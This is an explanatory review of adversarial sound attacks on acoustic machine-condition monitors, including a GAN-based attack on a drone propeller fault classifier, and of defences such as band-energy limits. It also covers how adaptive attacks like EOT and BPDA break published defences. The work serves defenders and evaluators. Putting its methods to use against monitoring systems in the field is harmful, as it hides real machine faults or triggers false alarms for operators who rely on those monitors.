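# Defences for acoustic monitoring classifiers against physically overlaid adversarial sound

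## How acoustic monitors hear, and what an added sound can change

Acoustic monitoring uses microphone recordings to judge the condition of a machine or detect an event such as breaking glass. Worn bearings, leaking pumps and unbalanced fans sound different from healthy ones, and an experienced maintenance engineer can often identify them by ear. An acoustic monitor makes the same judgement in software, usually with a neural network, a model with many numerical weights that a computer adjusts using example recordings.

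An acoustic monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a fault or event that it reports as normal, and a false alarm is a normal state that it reports as a fault or event. Both happen by accident, but someone can also cause them deliberately, because anyone within earshot of the microphone can add to what it records. An attack sound is one played near the microphone so that the monitor misclassifies the mixture. The attacker needs a loudspeaker but no access to the computer. Judging a defence against such attacks requires a little acoustics and some knowledge of how researchers test classifiers, because many published defences have failed once somebody attacked them carefully.

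### From microphone to decision

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for machine sound, a ten-second recording becomes 160,000 numbers. Before classifying the sound, most monitors convert these numbers into a log-mel spectrogram, which shows sound energy over time and frequency. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, uses a Fourier transform to find how much energy each frame holds at each frequency, sums those energies into a few dozen bands, and takes the logarithm of each sum. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates the ear by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wider ones at high frequencies.

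Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues (2019), in *MIMII Dataset*, used frames of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds), started a new frame every 512 samples, and kept 64 bands. This turned a ten-second clip into a grid of about 310 columns and 64 rows, which their model processed five columns at a time.

Because the picture shows the logarithm of the energy in each band, doubling the energy in a nearly silent band changes the picture as much as doubling it in the loudest one. The picture also leaves out phase (the position of each wave within its cycle), so an added sound can alter it without being aligned with the machine's waveform.

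How the software analyses the picture depends on which recordings its makers had. The review *Acoustic-Based Machine Condition Monitoring* divides the field into fault classification and anomaly detection. For classification, engineers record healthy machines and machines with known faults, label every recording, and train a model to reproduce the labels. One bearing-fault classifier in the review reached 94.7% accuracy this way. Anomaly detection needs only normal recordings. The model learns how the healthy machine sounds and gives each new clip an anomaly score, which measures how far the clip departs from that sound. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. The usual reason for choosing anomaly detection is that factories have plenty of normal recordings and few of any given fault.

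An ordinary classifier must assign one of its labels even to a sound unlike anything in its training data, so an attacker only has to move the mixture across a boundary between labels, in either direction. A false alarm should be easy to cause in an anomaly detector, since almost any odd noise may trigger one. Hiding a fault from it is harder, because the mixture has to resemble normal sound more closely than the fault alone did.

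### The MIMII recordings

A standard benchmark for both designs is MIMII, short for Malfunctioning Industrial Machine Investigation and Inspection. Purohit and colleagues at Hitachi recorded industrial fans, water pumps, slide rails (also called sliders in later papers) and solenoid valves, with seven machines of each type. They recorded the machines both healthy and with real faults: unbalanced or clogged fans, leaking pumps, rails without grease and contaminated valves. A ring of eight microphones stood 50 cm from the machine, or 10 cm for valves. The full set has 26,092 normal and 6,065 faulty ten-second clips, but papers that use it often give smaller totals. *Machine Anomalous Sound Detection Using Spectral-temporal Modulation Representations Derived from Machine-specific Filterbanks* (2024) counts 14,719 normal and 3,300 abnormal clips, exactly matching the original counts for four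 of the seven machines of each type (numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6).

The MIMII team recorded real factory noise separately from the machines and added it on a computer at three levels: with the machine 6 dB stronger than the noise, equally strong, and 6 dB weaker. They then trained a simple anomaly detector for each machine on normal clips only and measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random faulty clip scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. A detector that guesses would have an AUC of 0.5.

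| Machine type | AUC, machine 6 dB above noise | AUC, equal | AUC, machine 6 dB below noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Slide rail | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pump | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Valve | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Fans hum steadily and are the easiest case. Valves click at intervals, so their error averaged over ten seconds is very small, and in the loudest noise the valve detector performs close to chance. These are baseline results from 2019, and better detectors exist. They still give a useful lower bound on what an added sound can do, because ordinary noise, not optimised to fool a detector, lowered the AUC for fans by 0.24.

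Accuracy figures on MIMII are not always comparable. *Acoustic Signal Analysis with Deep Neural Network for Detecting Fault Diagnosis* (2023) splits the normal and abnormal clips 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, so its model is trained on faulty sound as well as normal sound. The successor dataset, *MIMII DUE* (2021), uses only normal sound for training, adds gearboxes, and changes operating speed, load and background noise between two parts of the data. A monitor that copes with such changes has to tolerate some unfamiliar sound, which may also help an attacker.

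### What reaches the microphone

With an attacker in the room, the recording is a sum of three parts:

$$y = h_m * s + h_a * d + n$$

Here $y$ is the signal that the microphone records, $s$ is the sound the machine emits, $d$ is the signal the attacker sends to the loudspeaker, and $n$ is the background noise. The symbols $h_m$ and $h_a$ represent the paths to the microphone from the machine and the loudspeaker. Each is an impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if that source emitted a single sharp click. It contains the direct sound followed by the echoes. The star means convolution, which replaces each sample of the source with a scaled copy of the impulse response and adds up the copies. $h_a$ also includes the loudspeaker's uneven frequency response. Experiments that mix the attack in software usually leave out $h_a$, which amounts to assuming a perfect loudspeaker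 and a room without echoes.

The attacker chooses $d$ and, within limits, where the loudspeaker stands. Everything else in the equation is outside the attacker's control, and much of it is unknown.

The usual measure of loudness is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which for an attack compares the power $P_m$ of the machine's part of the recording with the power $P_a$ of the attack's part:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_m}{P_a}$$

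Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the attack's amplitude is $10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$ times the machine's, and a higher SNR means a quieter attack. The ratio is 0.1 at 20 dB, about 0.32 at 10 dB, 1 at 0 dB and about 2 at −6 dB.

A quiet attack can matter because the spectrogram shows the energy in each band on a logarithmic scale. An attack 10 dB below the machine has a tenth of the machine's power. If the attacker spreads that power in proportion to the machine's own spectrum, every band rises by only 0.4 dB. If the attacker puts it all in a band that holds 1% of the machine's power, the energy in that band grows elevenfold, a rise of more than 10 dB, although the overall level still rises by only 0.4 dB.

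### Why adding is easier than cancelling

An attacker who wants a false alarm only has to add something. One who wants to hide a grinding bearing would prefer to subtract, and in principle sound allows this: play the fault's waveform upside down and the two cancel at the microphone. The trouble is timing. Let the amplitudes match perfectly and let the cancelling tone arrive late by $\tau$ seconds. For a tone of frequency $f$, the fraction of the amplitude that survives is

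$$\left|1 - e^{-2\pi i f \tau}\right| = 2\,\left|\sin(\pi f \tau)\right|$$

With a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds, a 100 Hz tone shrinks to 0.063 of its amplitude, a cut of about 24 dB, but a 1 kHz tone shrinks only to 0.62, about 4 dB. Near 1.7 kHz there is no reduction, and at 5 kHz the cancelling sound doubles the amplitude. Sound travels 3.4 cm in 0.1 milliseconds, so moving the loudspeaker by that distance is enough to cause the error. Microphone arrays use the same effect to help the defender. *Acoustic-Based Machine Condition Monitoring* explains that software shifts each channel by the travel time from one chosen source and adds the channels, so that source gets stronger while sounds from elsewhere partly cancel.

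Real fault sounds are harder for an attacker to cancel than pure tones. The hiss of a leak and the rattle of a loose belt are partly random, and the attacker cannot predict the random part in order to play its opposite. A steady low hum is more predictable, so an attacker with good equipment might remove some of it.

An attacker usually hides a fault by either masking it or misleading the model. Masking means raising the energy around the fault's signature until it no longer stands out, as factory noise does in the MIMII dataset. The added sound must be loud, and one at twice the machine's amplitude is hard to hide from people nearby. Misleading the model means adding a pattern that it associates with a healthy machine, as in an attack with generated sound on a drone propeller monitor. This can take far less energy, but it depends on details of the model, and the pattern must still work after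 travelling through the air.

### What limits a played attack

Researchers have mostly used speech to measure how sound changes between loudspeaker and microphone. In the 2020 study *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech with full knowledge of its internals. They took an attack that works when the audio file is fed straight to the model and played it in an echo-free chamber, half a metre from several phones. Even there, the phones' uneven frequency response was enough to make the attack fail. Between 2 and 4 kHz, one phone's sensitivity varied by 6 dB and another's by 3 dB. Ordinary rooms added echoes. At half a metre, the direct sound dominated, and an office, a corridor and a flat distorted it in much the same way. At 8 metres, the reflections were nearly as strong as the direct sound, and the distortion in the office no longer resembled that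 in the corridor.

The team overcame much of this by optimising the attack against a small set of measured paths, and then reached over 90% success at up to 6 metres in an office. Their design mainly worked in rooms with an SNR above 25 dB between played audio and background noise. Factories can be much noisier. In the middle condition in MIMII, factory noise is as strong as the machine sound, so an attack 10 dB quieter than the machine is also 10 dB quieter than the noise.

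Speech attacks of this kind have another advantage over attacks on machine monitoring. In *Metamorph*, the loudspeaker plays the carrier speech and the perturbation as one file, so their relative timing is fixed and distance weakens both equally. The speech results do not cover the case of a machine, which makes its own sound. The attacker's sound then arrives at an unknown point in the machine's cycle, and moving the loudspeaker further away weakens only the attacker's sound. In open air, a loudspeaker 2 metres away has to play 12 dB louder than one at 50 cm for the same effect.

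An attack played through air also has to be louder. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) optimised their attacks on DeepSpeech over 615 recorded room responses and added noise, and the attacks succeeded in all ten plays at half a metre. The SNRs ran from 0.2 to 13.4 dB, so the perturbation had between 98% and 21% of the amplitude of the music carrying it. Purely digital attacks on speaker recognition often sit near 31 dB, below 3% of the amplitude. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the direction of the difference is hardly in doubt. More recent work has made little progress towards testing in noisy places. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a speaker-recognition study, tested three loudspeakers and three phones, all at 0.3 metres in a soundproof studio.

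An attacker can deal with unknown timing by using a universal attack sound, a single fixed sound that causes errors on most recordings, instead of computing a new one for each. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) points out that this matters for attacks played aloud because the attacker does not have to know what the microphone will pick up.

### Attackers who know the defence

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit sounds and observe the output. Either kind of attacker may or may not know about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system, including any filter or detector. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes four cases. A white-box attack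 is not adaptive if the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended model and ignores the filter it will later pass through. Many encouraging results come from this kind of test. Researchers report them as attack success rate, the share of originally correct decisions that the attack changes, or as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the defended model still gets right.

White-box attacks generally follow the gradient. The attacker computes how the model's error would change with each input sample, nudges every sample in the direction that raises the error, reduces the result to the permitted loudness, and repeats this hundreds of times. A defence can disrupt this search without removing any of the model's mistakes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied this effect, called gradient masking, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The gradient gives no useful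 guidance, although inputs that fool the model still lie close by. Rounding each sample to a coarse grid masks the gradient because a tiny nudge then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Random noise also masks it because each gradient is correct only for one draw of the noise.

Evaluators have a standard remedy for each. For randomness they use expectation over transformation (EOT): run the defended model $K$ times on the same input, with fresh randomness each time, and follow the average of the resulting gradients $g_1$ to $g_K$,

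$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}$$

Yakura and Sakuma's averaging over rooms is the same idea, with the room as the random part. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps that can't be differentiated, such as rounding or compression. The evaluator runs the real step forwards to get the model's actual output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had been used. If the step returns something close to its input, the stand-in can return its input unchanged.

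Gradient masking leaves signs in a published evaluation. A black-box attack should never beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker knows strictly more. An attack with no loudness limit should always succeed eventually, because it can drown out the original sound. If a paper reports otherwise, its attack's optimisation probably got stuck. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

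### What re-tests have found

After that, researchers who proposed defences began to run adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had helped. They took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all published with some adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one with well-known techniques.

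Some of the original tests stopped too early. One defence, which trained several image models to make different mistakes, had a reported robust accuracy of 48%. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, using 250 iterations reduced it to 10%, and repeated runs with a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. Another defence blended each input with other images before classifying it. Its accuracy was about 57% under the adaptive attack in the original paper, but 43.9% under an attack that included the blending step. The same model without blending scored 42.5%.

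One of the thirteen defences dealt with sound. It detected attacks on speech recognition by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript, on the assumption that a perturbation would stop working when the recording was cut. Tramèr and colleagues optimised for both transcripts at once and fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The defence raised the median perturbation they needed from 41 to 46 units on a 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 dB. They concluded that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test and that no single way of testing works for every defence, though they did not dismiss such ideas as worthless.

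In the broadest follow-up for audio, Chen, Zhao and colleagues put 22 input transformations in front of speaker-recognition models and attacked them digitally. Most failed against adaptive attacks. Compression at a constant bit rate withstood BPDA, but they attributed this to the poor fit of the "no change" stand-in and left a better one to future work. An adaptive black-box attack cut the accuracy of one such compression scheme by 53.3%, so its survival in the white-box test is weak evidence that it is robust. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports at most 4% robust accuracy for smoothing, downsampling and band filters under white-box attack.

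Estimates of a single defence's robustness can also fall over successive evaluations. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and any perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objected that most tests of such defences had treated BPDA as the strongest possible attack, and also questioned DiffPure's own gradient method. According to *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure's robust accuracy was 71.29% in the original paper, 51.13% under the best practice of 2023, and 45.83% when the attack used the full gradient with enough averaging.

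Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced an image defence's accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on one dataset and from 48% to 14% on another. The defence had passed AutoAttack, a widely used automatic test suite. One of the defence's authors found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that had allowed perturbations ten times over the limit. The re-testers now recommend saving the finished attack inputs and checking them with a separate program. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still describe robustness testing in general as inconsistent and unreliable, partly because of unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

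All these re-tests fed files directly to a model, most of them images and the rest speech. An attack through a loudspeaker in a factory is weaker, so the percentages probably overstate the danger to a machine monitor. They do show that a defence's success against a fixed attack is a poor predictor of its success against other attacks. Adversarial training, in which the model trains on perturbations optimised against it as it learns, is the main method that kept a good part of its claimed effect when re-tested. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it reduces ordinary accuracy and that the protection does not extend to other kinds of attack. A monitor trained against faint changes to a file may therefore gain little protection against a louder sound from across the room.

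## A drone propeller monitor misled by generated sound

The published experiment on machine monitors that comes closest to a loudspeaker attack used drone propellers. In *A Generative Adversarial Network-based Attack for Audio-based Condition Monitoring Systems*, Ba Nabila, Viegas and colleagues (2023) trained three networks to recognise broken propellers, then generated sounds that caused errors when mixed with the drone's noise. They tested no defence, but they suggested an upper limit on the energy in each frequency band and gave a reason it might fail. This check would be among the cheapest for an operator, so it matters whether that reason is correct.

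### The drone and its monitor

The team mounted a microphone array on a Holybro X500, a drone with four propellers. An autopilot flew the drone for about five minutes at a time, for a total of two hours with intact propellers and two hours with one to four damaged ones. The team cut the recordings into one-second clips at 16,000 samples a second and turned each clip into a log-mel spectrogram with 80 bands. They then trained ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-169, three networks originally designed for images, to label each clip normal or faulty.

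The paper reports performance as F-measure, which combines both kinds of error in one number. With faults as the class to find,

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of faults the monitor reports, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. A perfect monitor scores 1. On equal numbers of normal and faulty clips, a monitor that always answers "faulty" still scores 0.67, so a score near that value can belong to a useless monitor.

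### A generator trained on differences

The experiment assumes a black-box attacker, who knows neither the network nor how it processes the sound. The attacker can record the drone continuously, has a loudspeaker within range of the monitor's microphone, and already has recordings of the drone in both states. Those existing recordings may be the hardest part to obtain, since even factories have few recordings of any given fault. Mass-produced drones are an exception because anyone can buy the same model and break a propeller.

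From these recordings the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models that learn by competing. A generator produces sounds, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. Ba Nabila and colleagues adapted Fre-GAN, a system for turning spectrograms back into audio. Their generator receives the spectrogram of a clip in one state, $x_B$, and learns to imitate the difference between a clip in the opposite state, $x_T$, and that clip:

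$$d = x_T - x_B$$

If a loudspeaker delivered exactly this sound in sync with the drone, the microphone would record $x_B + (x_T - x_B) = x_T$. This would make a healthy drone sound broken or a broken one sound healthy.

The tested attack can't have worked by cancelling the drone's sound and replacing it with another. The difference between two unsynchronised recordings has about twice the power of either, which makes it 3 dB louder than the drone, but the team mixed in its generated sounds 10 dB quieter than the drone. Those sounds therefore had about 22% of the amplitude needed. The generator also receives a spectrogram without phase information, so it can't produce a waveform that cancels the drone's. It can produce a faint sound with features of both states, and any success must come from misleading the networks.

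For comparison, the team mixed in voices, cars and engines from a Microsoft noise collection, also at 10 dB SNR. The table gives the F-measure for each test, with the false alarm and miss rates in brackets.

| Network | Clean | Ordinary noise | Attack meant to cause false alarms | Attack meant to cause misses | Attack meant to cause both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.96 (6%, 2%) | 0.90 (16%, 4%) | 0.75 (18%, 29%) | 0.86 (25%, 6%) | 0.78 (15%, 27%) |
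| AlexNet | 0.96 (6%, 3%) | 0.90 (15%, 5%) | 0.68 (94%, 1%) | 0.79 (4%, 32%) | 0.72 (8%, 39%) |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.97 (4%, 2%) | 0.90 (13%, 8%) | 0.53 (22%, 56%) | 0.73 (6%, 39%) | 0.56 (8%, 57%) |

In all nine attack tests, the F-measure was lower than with ordinary noise of the same strength, but the attacks often did not cause the intended kind of error. Sounds meant to cause false alarms did so on AlexNet, which classified 94% of normal clips as faulty, but mainly caused misses on DenseNet-169 and ResNet-18. Sounds meant to hide damage worked on AlexNet and DenseNet-169 but had little effect on ResNet-18, where the miss rate was 6%, compared with 4% under ordinary noise. The two ResNet-18 results would fit the intended effects if they were swapped, so they may have been mislabelled, but that would not explain the DenseNet-169 result. An attacker who doesn't know which network the monitor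 uses could probably cause errors but could not rely on causing the intended kind.

Under the attack that makes DenseNet-169 miss 57% of faulty clips, the model still labels 43% of them as faulty, compared with 8% of normal clips. An operator who counted alarms over a minute could therefore probably tell a damaged drone from a healthy one. This assumes that the errors occur evenly across flights. The paper gives only averages, and counting would not help on any flight where the attack hid the damage completely. Counting would not help AlexNet against the false-alarm attack either.

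### How much the experiment establishes

Ba Nabila and colleagues call the attack realistic because the attacker never touches the monitor's software. In their test, they overlaid the generated sounds on recorded clips, and they report no loudspeaker, distance or room. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* treats all three as variables in an attack played through a loudspeaker, along with the microphone and its angle to the loudspeaker.

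Playback through air might weaken this attack less than it weakens the faintest speech attacks. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that perturbations below 0.002 of full scale can fail after timing errors of less than a millisecond, while synthetic voices survive re-recording better because they imitate broad features of speech. The generated drone sounds are more like the synthetic voices, since they have 32% of the machine's amplitude and imitate broad features of the propellers. This similarity gives defenders reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the attack works through air.

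It is also harder to make the attack loud enough when the target is flying. If the propellers are 25 cm from the microphone and the loudspeaker is on the ground 10 metres away, the attack loses 32 dB relative to the propellers in open air. To arrive 10 dB quieter than the propellers, it has to start 22 dB louder. The attack is also delayed because the generator needs a recording of the drone before it can produce a sound. A pump bolted to the floor, with a loudspeaker hidden beside it, would be an easier target.

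Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. The text first gives the attack's SNR as about 20, then reports tests at 10. It also gives ResNet-18's false-alarm rate under attack as 0.36%, but the table lists 0.18, or 18%. The table is more likely to be right, because on balanced data, false alarms of 18% and misses of 29% give the printed F-measure of 0.75, whereas false alarms of 36% would give 0.69. The abstract gives a mean success rate of 40% without a formula. Averaging the rates of intended errors over the six attacks with a single aim gives 35%, which includes errors the networks would have made without the attack.

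The comparison with ordinary noise also has a weakness, because voices and cars have different spectra from a drone. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the generated sound from that of any added propeller noise. A recording of a second drone at the same level would have been a better control, as would a plain recording of broken propellers. If either had done as much harm, attackers would not need a generator.

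### Near-copies in the test set

The most serious doubt concerns the clean scores. Four hours contain 14,400 seconds, but the paper counts over 432,000 one-second clips, 30 for each second of flight. The likeliest explanation is that the clips overlap. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the share of samples that two neighbouring windows have in common as

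$$\frac{L - s}{L}$$

for windows of length $L$ that start $s$ apart. With 30 evenly spaced starts a second, neighbours share 29/30 of their samples, or 97%.

The team then randomly assigned 60% of the clips to training, 30% to testing and 10% to validation. Each test clip shares at least 93% of its samples with each of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side. The chance that none of the four is in the training set is $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, so nearly every test clip would have a near-copy in the training set. If the team instead counted each microphone in the array separately, the clips would overlap less in time, but the test set would still contain recordings of the same moments as the training set.

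Near-copies matter because a network can do well by memorising a stretch of flight instead of learning what damage sounds like. Working with other machine data, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, found that careless splitting could raise measured accuracy to 99.9% when genuine accuracy was about 20 to 60%. Removing the overlap does not prevent leakage if the same physical part appears in both the training and test data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies of bearing vibration, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40 to 60% when the test bearings were not in the training data. Part of such a fall could come from having fewer bearings to train on, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained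 model fixed and changed only the test recordings. They attribute the remaining gap to leakage.

A valid test of the drone monitor would use flights, and preferably propellers, that are entirely absent from the training data. The published scores of 0.96 and 0.97 are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on another drone.

The effect of leakage on the attack results is harder to judge. Networks that rely on memorised details may be unusually easy to disturb, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. The paper also doesn't report whether the attacker's recordings came from flights other than those used to train the monitor. Leakage affects the tests with ordinary noise too, so the difference between the noise and attack scores at equal strength is better evidence than either score alone. No later study seems to have repeated the drone experiment with separate flights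 or with the attack played through a loudspeaker.

### A limit on the energy in each band

Ba Nabila and colleagues point out that added sound raises the energy in some bands of the spectrogram, so a threshold on each band could expose it. They add that monitors commonly normalise their inputs, and conclude that the attack remains viable in a typical system. They did not measure how well the thresholds work or how normalising affects them.

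In a simplified example, the spectrogram has four bands, in which a healthy machine produces 60, 50, 40 and 30 dB. Damage raises the third band by 6 dB. The operator flags any clip with a band more than 3 dB above its healthy level. To hide the damage, an attacker adds sound in the other three bands until each has also risen by 6 dB. Normalising each clip subtracts that clip's own average from every band.

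| Clip | Measured energy in the four bands (dB) | Clip average | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60, 50, 40, 30 | 45 | +15, +5, −5, −15 |
| Damaged | 60, 50, 46, 30 | 46.5 | +13.5, +3.5, −0.5, −16.5 |
| Damaged, with attack | 66, 56, 46, 36 | 51 | +15, +5, −5, −15 |

Before normalising, the damaged clip exceeds the limit in the third band, and the attack only adds three more violations. Sound that is not synchronised with the machine can raise the average energy in a band but can't lower it. After normalising, however, the attacked clip is identical to the healthy one. The attack raised the average that normalising subtracts, so the third band's normalised value fell, even though the loudspeaker could not reduce the energy in that band. Because the normalised clips are identical, neither a limit on the normalised values nor a network that receives only those values can detect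 this attack.

However, the objection applies only to systems that normalise each clip separately. Many systems instead subtract a fixed average, computed once from the training recordings. In the example, that would leave the attacked clip 6 dB above the healthy one in every band. Ba Nabila and colleagues don't specify which kind of normalisation they mean. If a system does normalise clip by clip, its operator can still measure the energy beforehand with a few lines of code. The attack in the example also needs about three times the machine's power, so people nearby would notice it.

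Quiet attacks are a bigger problem for the threshold, with or without normalising. If the operator tolerates a rise of $T$ decibels in a band, an attacker can add power $P_a$ to a band with normal power $P_m$ as long as

$$\frac{P_a}{P_m} \le 10^{T/10} - 1$$

A tolerance of 3 dB in a frequency band lets an attack add as much power as the machine produces in that band. With a tolerance of 1 dB, the attack has to be about 6 dB below the machine. An attack that follows the machine's spectrum at 20 dB below its level raises each band by only 0.04 dB.

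The generated sounds may well be strong in the same frequency bands as the drone, because the generator learned to imitate differences between recordings of one drone. At 10 dB SNR, the attack would then raise the energy in most bands by about 0.4 dB. Even in a band where damage raises the energy by 6 dB, the attack would raise a healthy clip's energy by only about 1 dB. If this is right, the tested attack would stay within a 3 dB limit without being made quieter. This is an estimate, because the paper doesn't give the spectra of the generated sounds.

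A much tighter limit would cause false alarms. Rotor noise is partly random, and for random noise the energy at a single Fourier frequency varies from frame to frame by as much as its average. A one-second clip holds about 16 non-overlapping frames of 1,024 samples, and averaging over them reduces the variation to roughly a quarter, or 1 dB, in a very narrow band. Wider bands vary less. Averaging over 100 seconds reduces the variation to 0.1 dB, but in that time the drone turns, climbs and meets gusts of wind, which probably change its real level by more than that. The check would therefore suit a pump running at constant speed better than a drone.

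The limit is most useful against missed damage when the damage is obvious. If a fault alone pushes a band over its limit, added sound can't bring that band back under it, even if the sound misleads the network. The limit doesn't help with faults too subtle to cross it, which are the reason for using a network. An attacker can also still cause false alarms. A quiet attack can stay under the limit and make the network report damage. A loud attack exceeds the limit, so the operator has to investigate an undamaged machine.

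### Attacks with more knowledge

In *Adversarial attacks against acoustic monitoring of industrial machines*, Ntalampiras (2022) used four digital methods to attack a monitor of fans, pumps, slide rails and valves, trying to cause either false alarms or misses. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient, while projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. The Jacobian saliency map method changes only a few points, chosen for their influence on the decision. The Carlini and Wagner method tries to cause a wrong answer while keeping the largest change to any point as small as possible.

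*Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (Ntalampiras, 2022) used the same four methods on a classifier of gunshots, car crashes and ordinary street sounds. The saliency method turned street sounds into false alarms almost every time. Hiding a gunshot or crash was much harder and succeeded at best about 15% of the time. Ntalampiras suggests that such abrupt sounds are difficult to smooth away. Damaged propellers sound more or less steady, and Ba Nabila and colleagues often found misses easier to cause than false alarms, so this pattern does not carry over to machines.

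These attacks changed the spectrogram directly, which a loudspeaker can't do. A played sound spreads over neighbouring frames and bands, and on average it only adds energy. In three examples of the saliency method, two of which failed to fool the classifier, Ntalampiras observed that the attack tended to add elements to the spectrogram instead of distorting existing ones. A loudspeaker could imitate the additions. In the street-sound experiment, the classifier was less confident about false alarms forced by the attack than about untouched street sounds, so low confidence might serve as a warning sign. Its confidence was about the same for hidden events as for untouched ones, so a confidence check would help only against false alarms, and an attacker who knew of it could optimise for high confidence too.

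In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024) did include the sound's path, although in a simulation. Their detector listens for a submarine in a 100-metre square of open water. The attack comes from a separate source about 8 metres from the submarine, directly between it and the detector. The submarine emits a pure tone, which counts as an intruder up to 400 Hz and as harmless from 410 to 800 Hz. The simulation also adds random noise at the detector.

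| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

The attacks were often weak. In two examples from Bassett and colleagues, the attack had about a tenth and a twentieth of the submarine's amplitude (20 and 26 dB below it). Even perfect cancellation at a tenth of the amplitude would leave 90% of the tone, so here too the attack misled the networks without removing the sound. In the first example, the detector's confidence that an intruder was present fell from 99.0% to 0.01%.

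The attacker has to know almost everything about the setup to achieve this result. Bassett and colleagues gave their attacker the network's weights and the exact path through the water, with every position fixed. They also computed a new attack for each recording, including its random noise, which nobody could know in advance at sea. They leave to future work the problem of making a sound that works regardless of the noise. The near-zero accuracy is best read as the worst case for an undefended classifier of simple tones. It does show that travel through a medium gives no protection by itself. An attacker who knows the path can include it as one more fixed calculation between the loudspeaker and the network, and computing about 2,400 attacks took the team only a few hours.

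### A drone that changes its own sound

Later work on drones has tested a defence for navigation rather than fault detection. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) simulated a drone that locates itself in a room from the echoes of its own rotors. One fixed attack sound, played from a loudspeaker in the room, raised the average position error from just under 5% to 37.4% of the full range.

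Their defence uses something the attacker doesn't control, the timing of the rotors. Let $r(t)$ be the rotor sound at the microphone and $p(t)$ the attack, both repeating over a cycle. The drone records once normally and once with all rotors delayed by $j$ samples. At time $j$ the delayed rotors sound as they did at time 0 in the normal recording, so subtracting one from the other removes them:

$$[\,r(0) + p(j)\,] - [\,r(0) + p(0)\,] = p(j) - p(0)$$

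Repeating this for every $j$ recovers the attack sound except for one unknown constant, and the drone can then subtract it from what it records. In the simulation, this brought the error below 6%. Recovering a single attack waveform took several seconds.

The method works only if the attack repeats exactly from one cycle to the next. Shor and colleagues tested no adaptive attacker, and they argue that one could not react instantly because sound takes time to travel. But a constantly changing sound would spoil the subtraction without the attacker having to react. Shor and colleagues expect a sound out of step with the rotors to be easy to detect, which may be less true outdoors than in a quiet simulated room. The idea could be worth trying on a fan or pump with adjustable speed, because changing the speed should change the sound of a real fault but not a sound from a loudspeaker.

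### Who might be at the loudspeaker

A defence for an acoustic monitor has to deal with very different attackers, including some with no special knowledge. Ordinary noise at 10 dB SNR tripled DenseNet-169's false alarms, and someone with a recording of a broken propeller could try playing it.

An attacker with recordings of both states can train a generator, as in the drone experiment. An attacker who buys the same commercial monitor can also feed it sounds and observe the output, or extract the network and compute gradients. A drone in flight constantly changes the sound path from a hidden loudspeaker to the microphone, but if the machine and microphone stay in place, an attacker with the monitor may also be able to measure that path. This brings the conditions closer to those in the underwater simulation.

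An attacker who learns the limits on band energy can penalise the generator during training whenever its sound exceeds them, without seeing the classifier. Keeping the limits secret would help only until an attacker works them out by playing gradually louder sounds and watching for the alarm.

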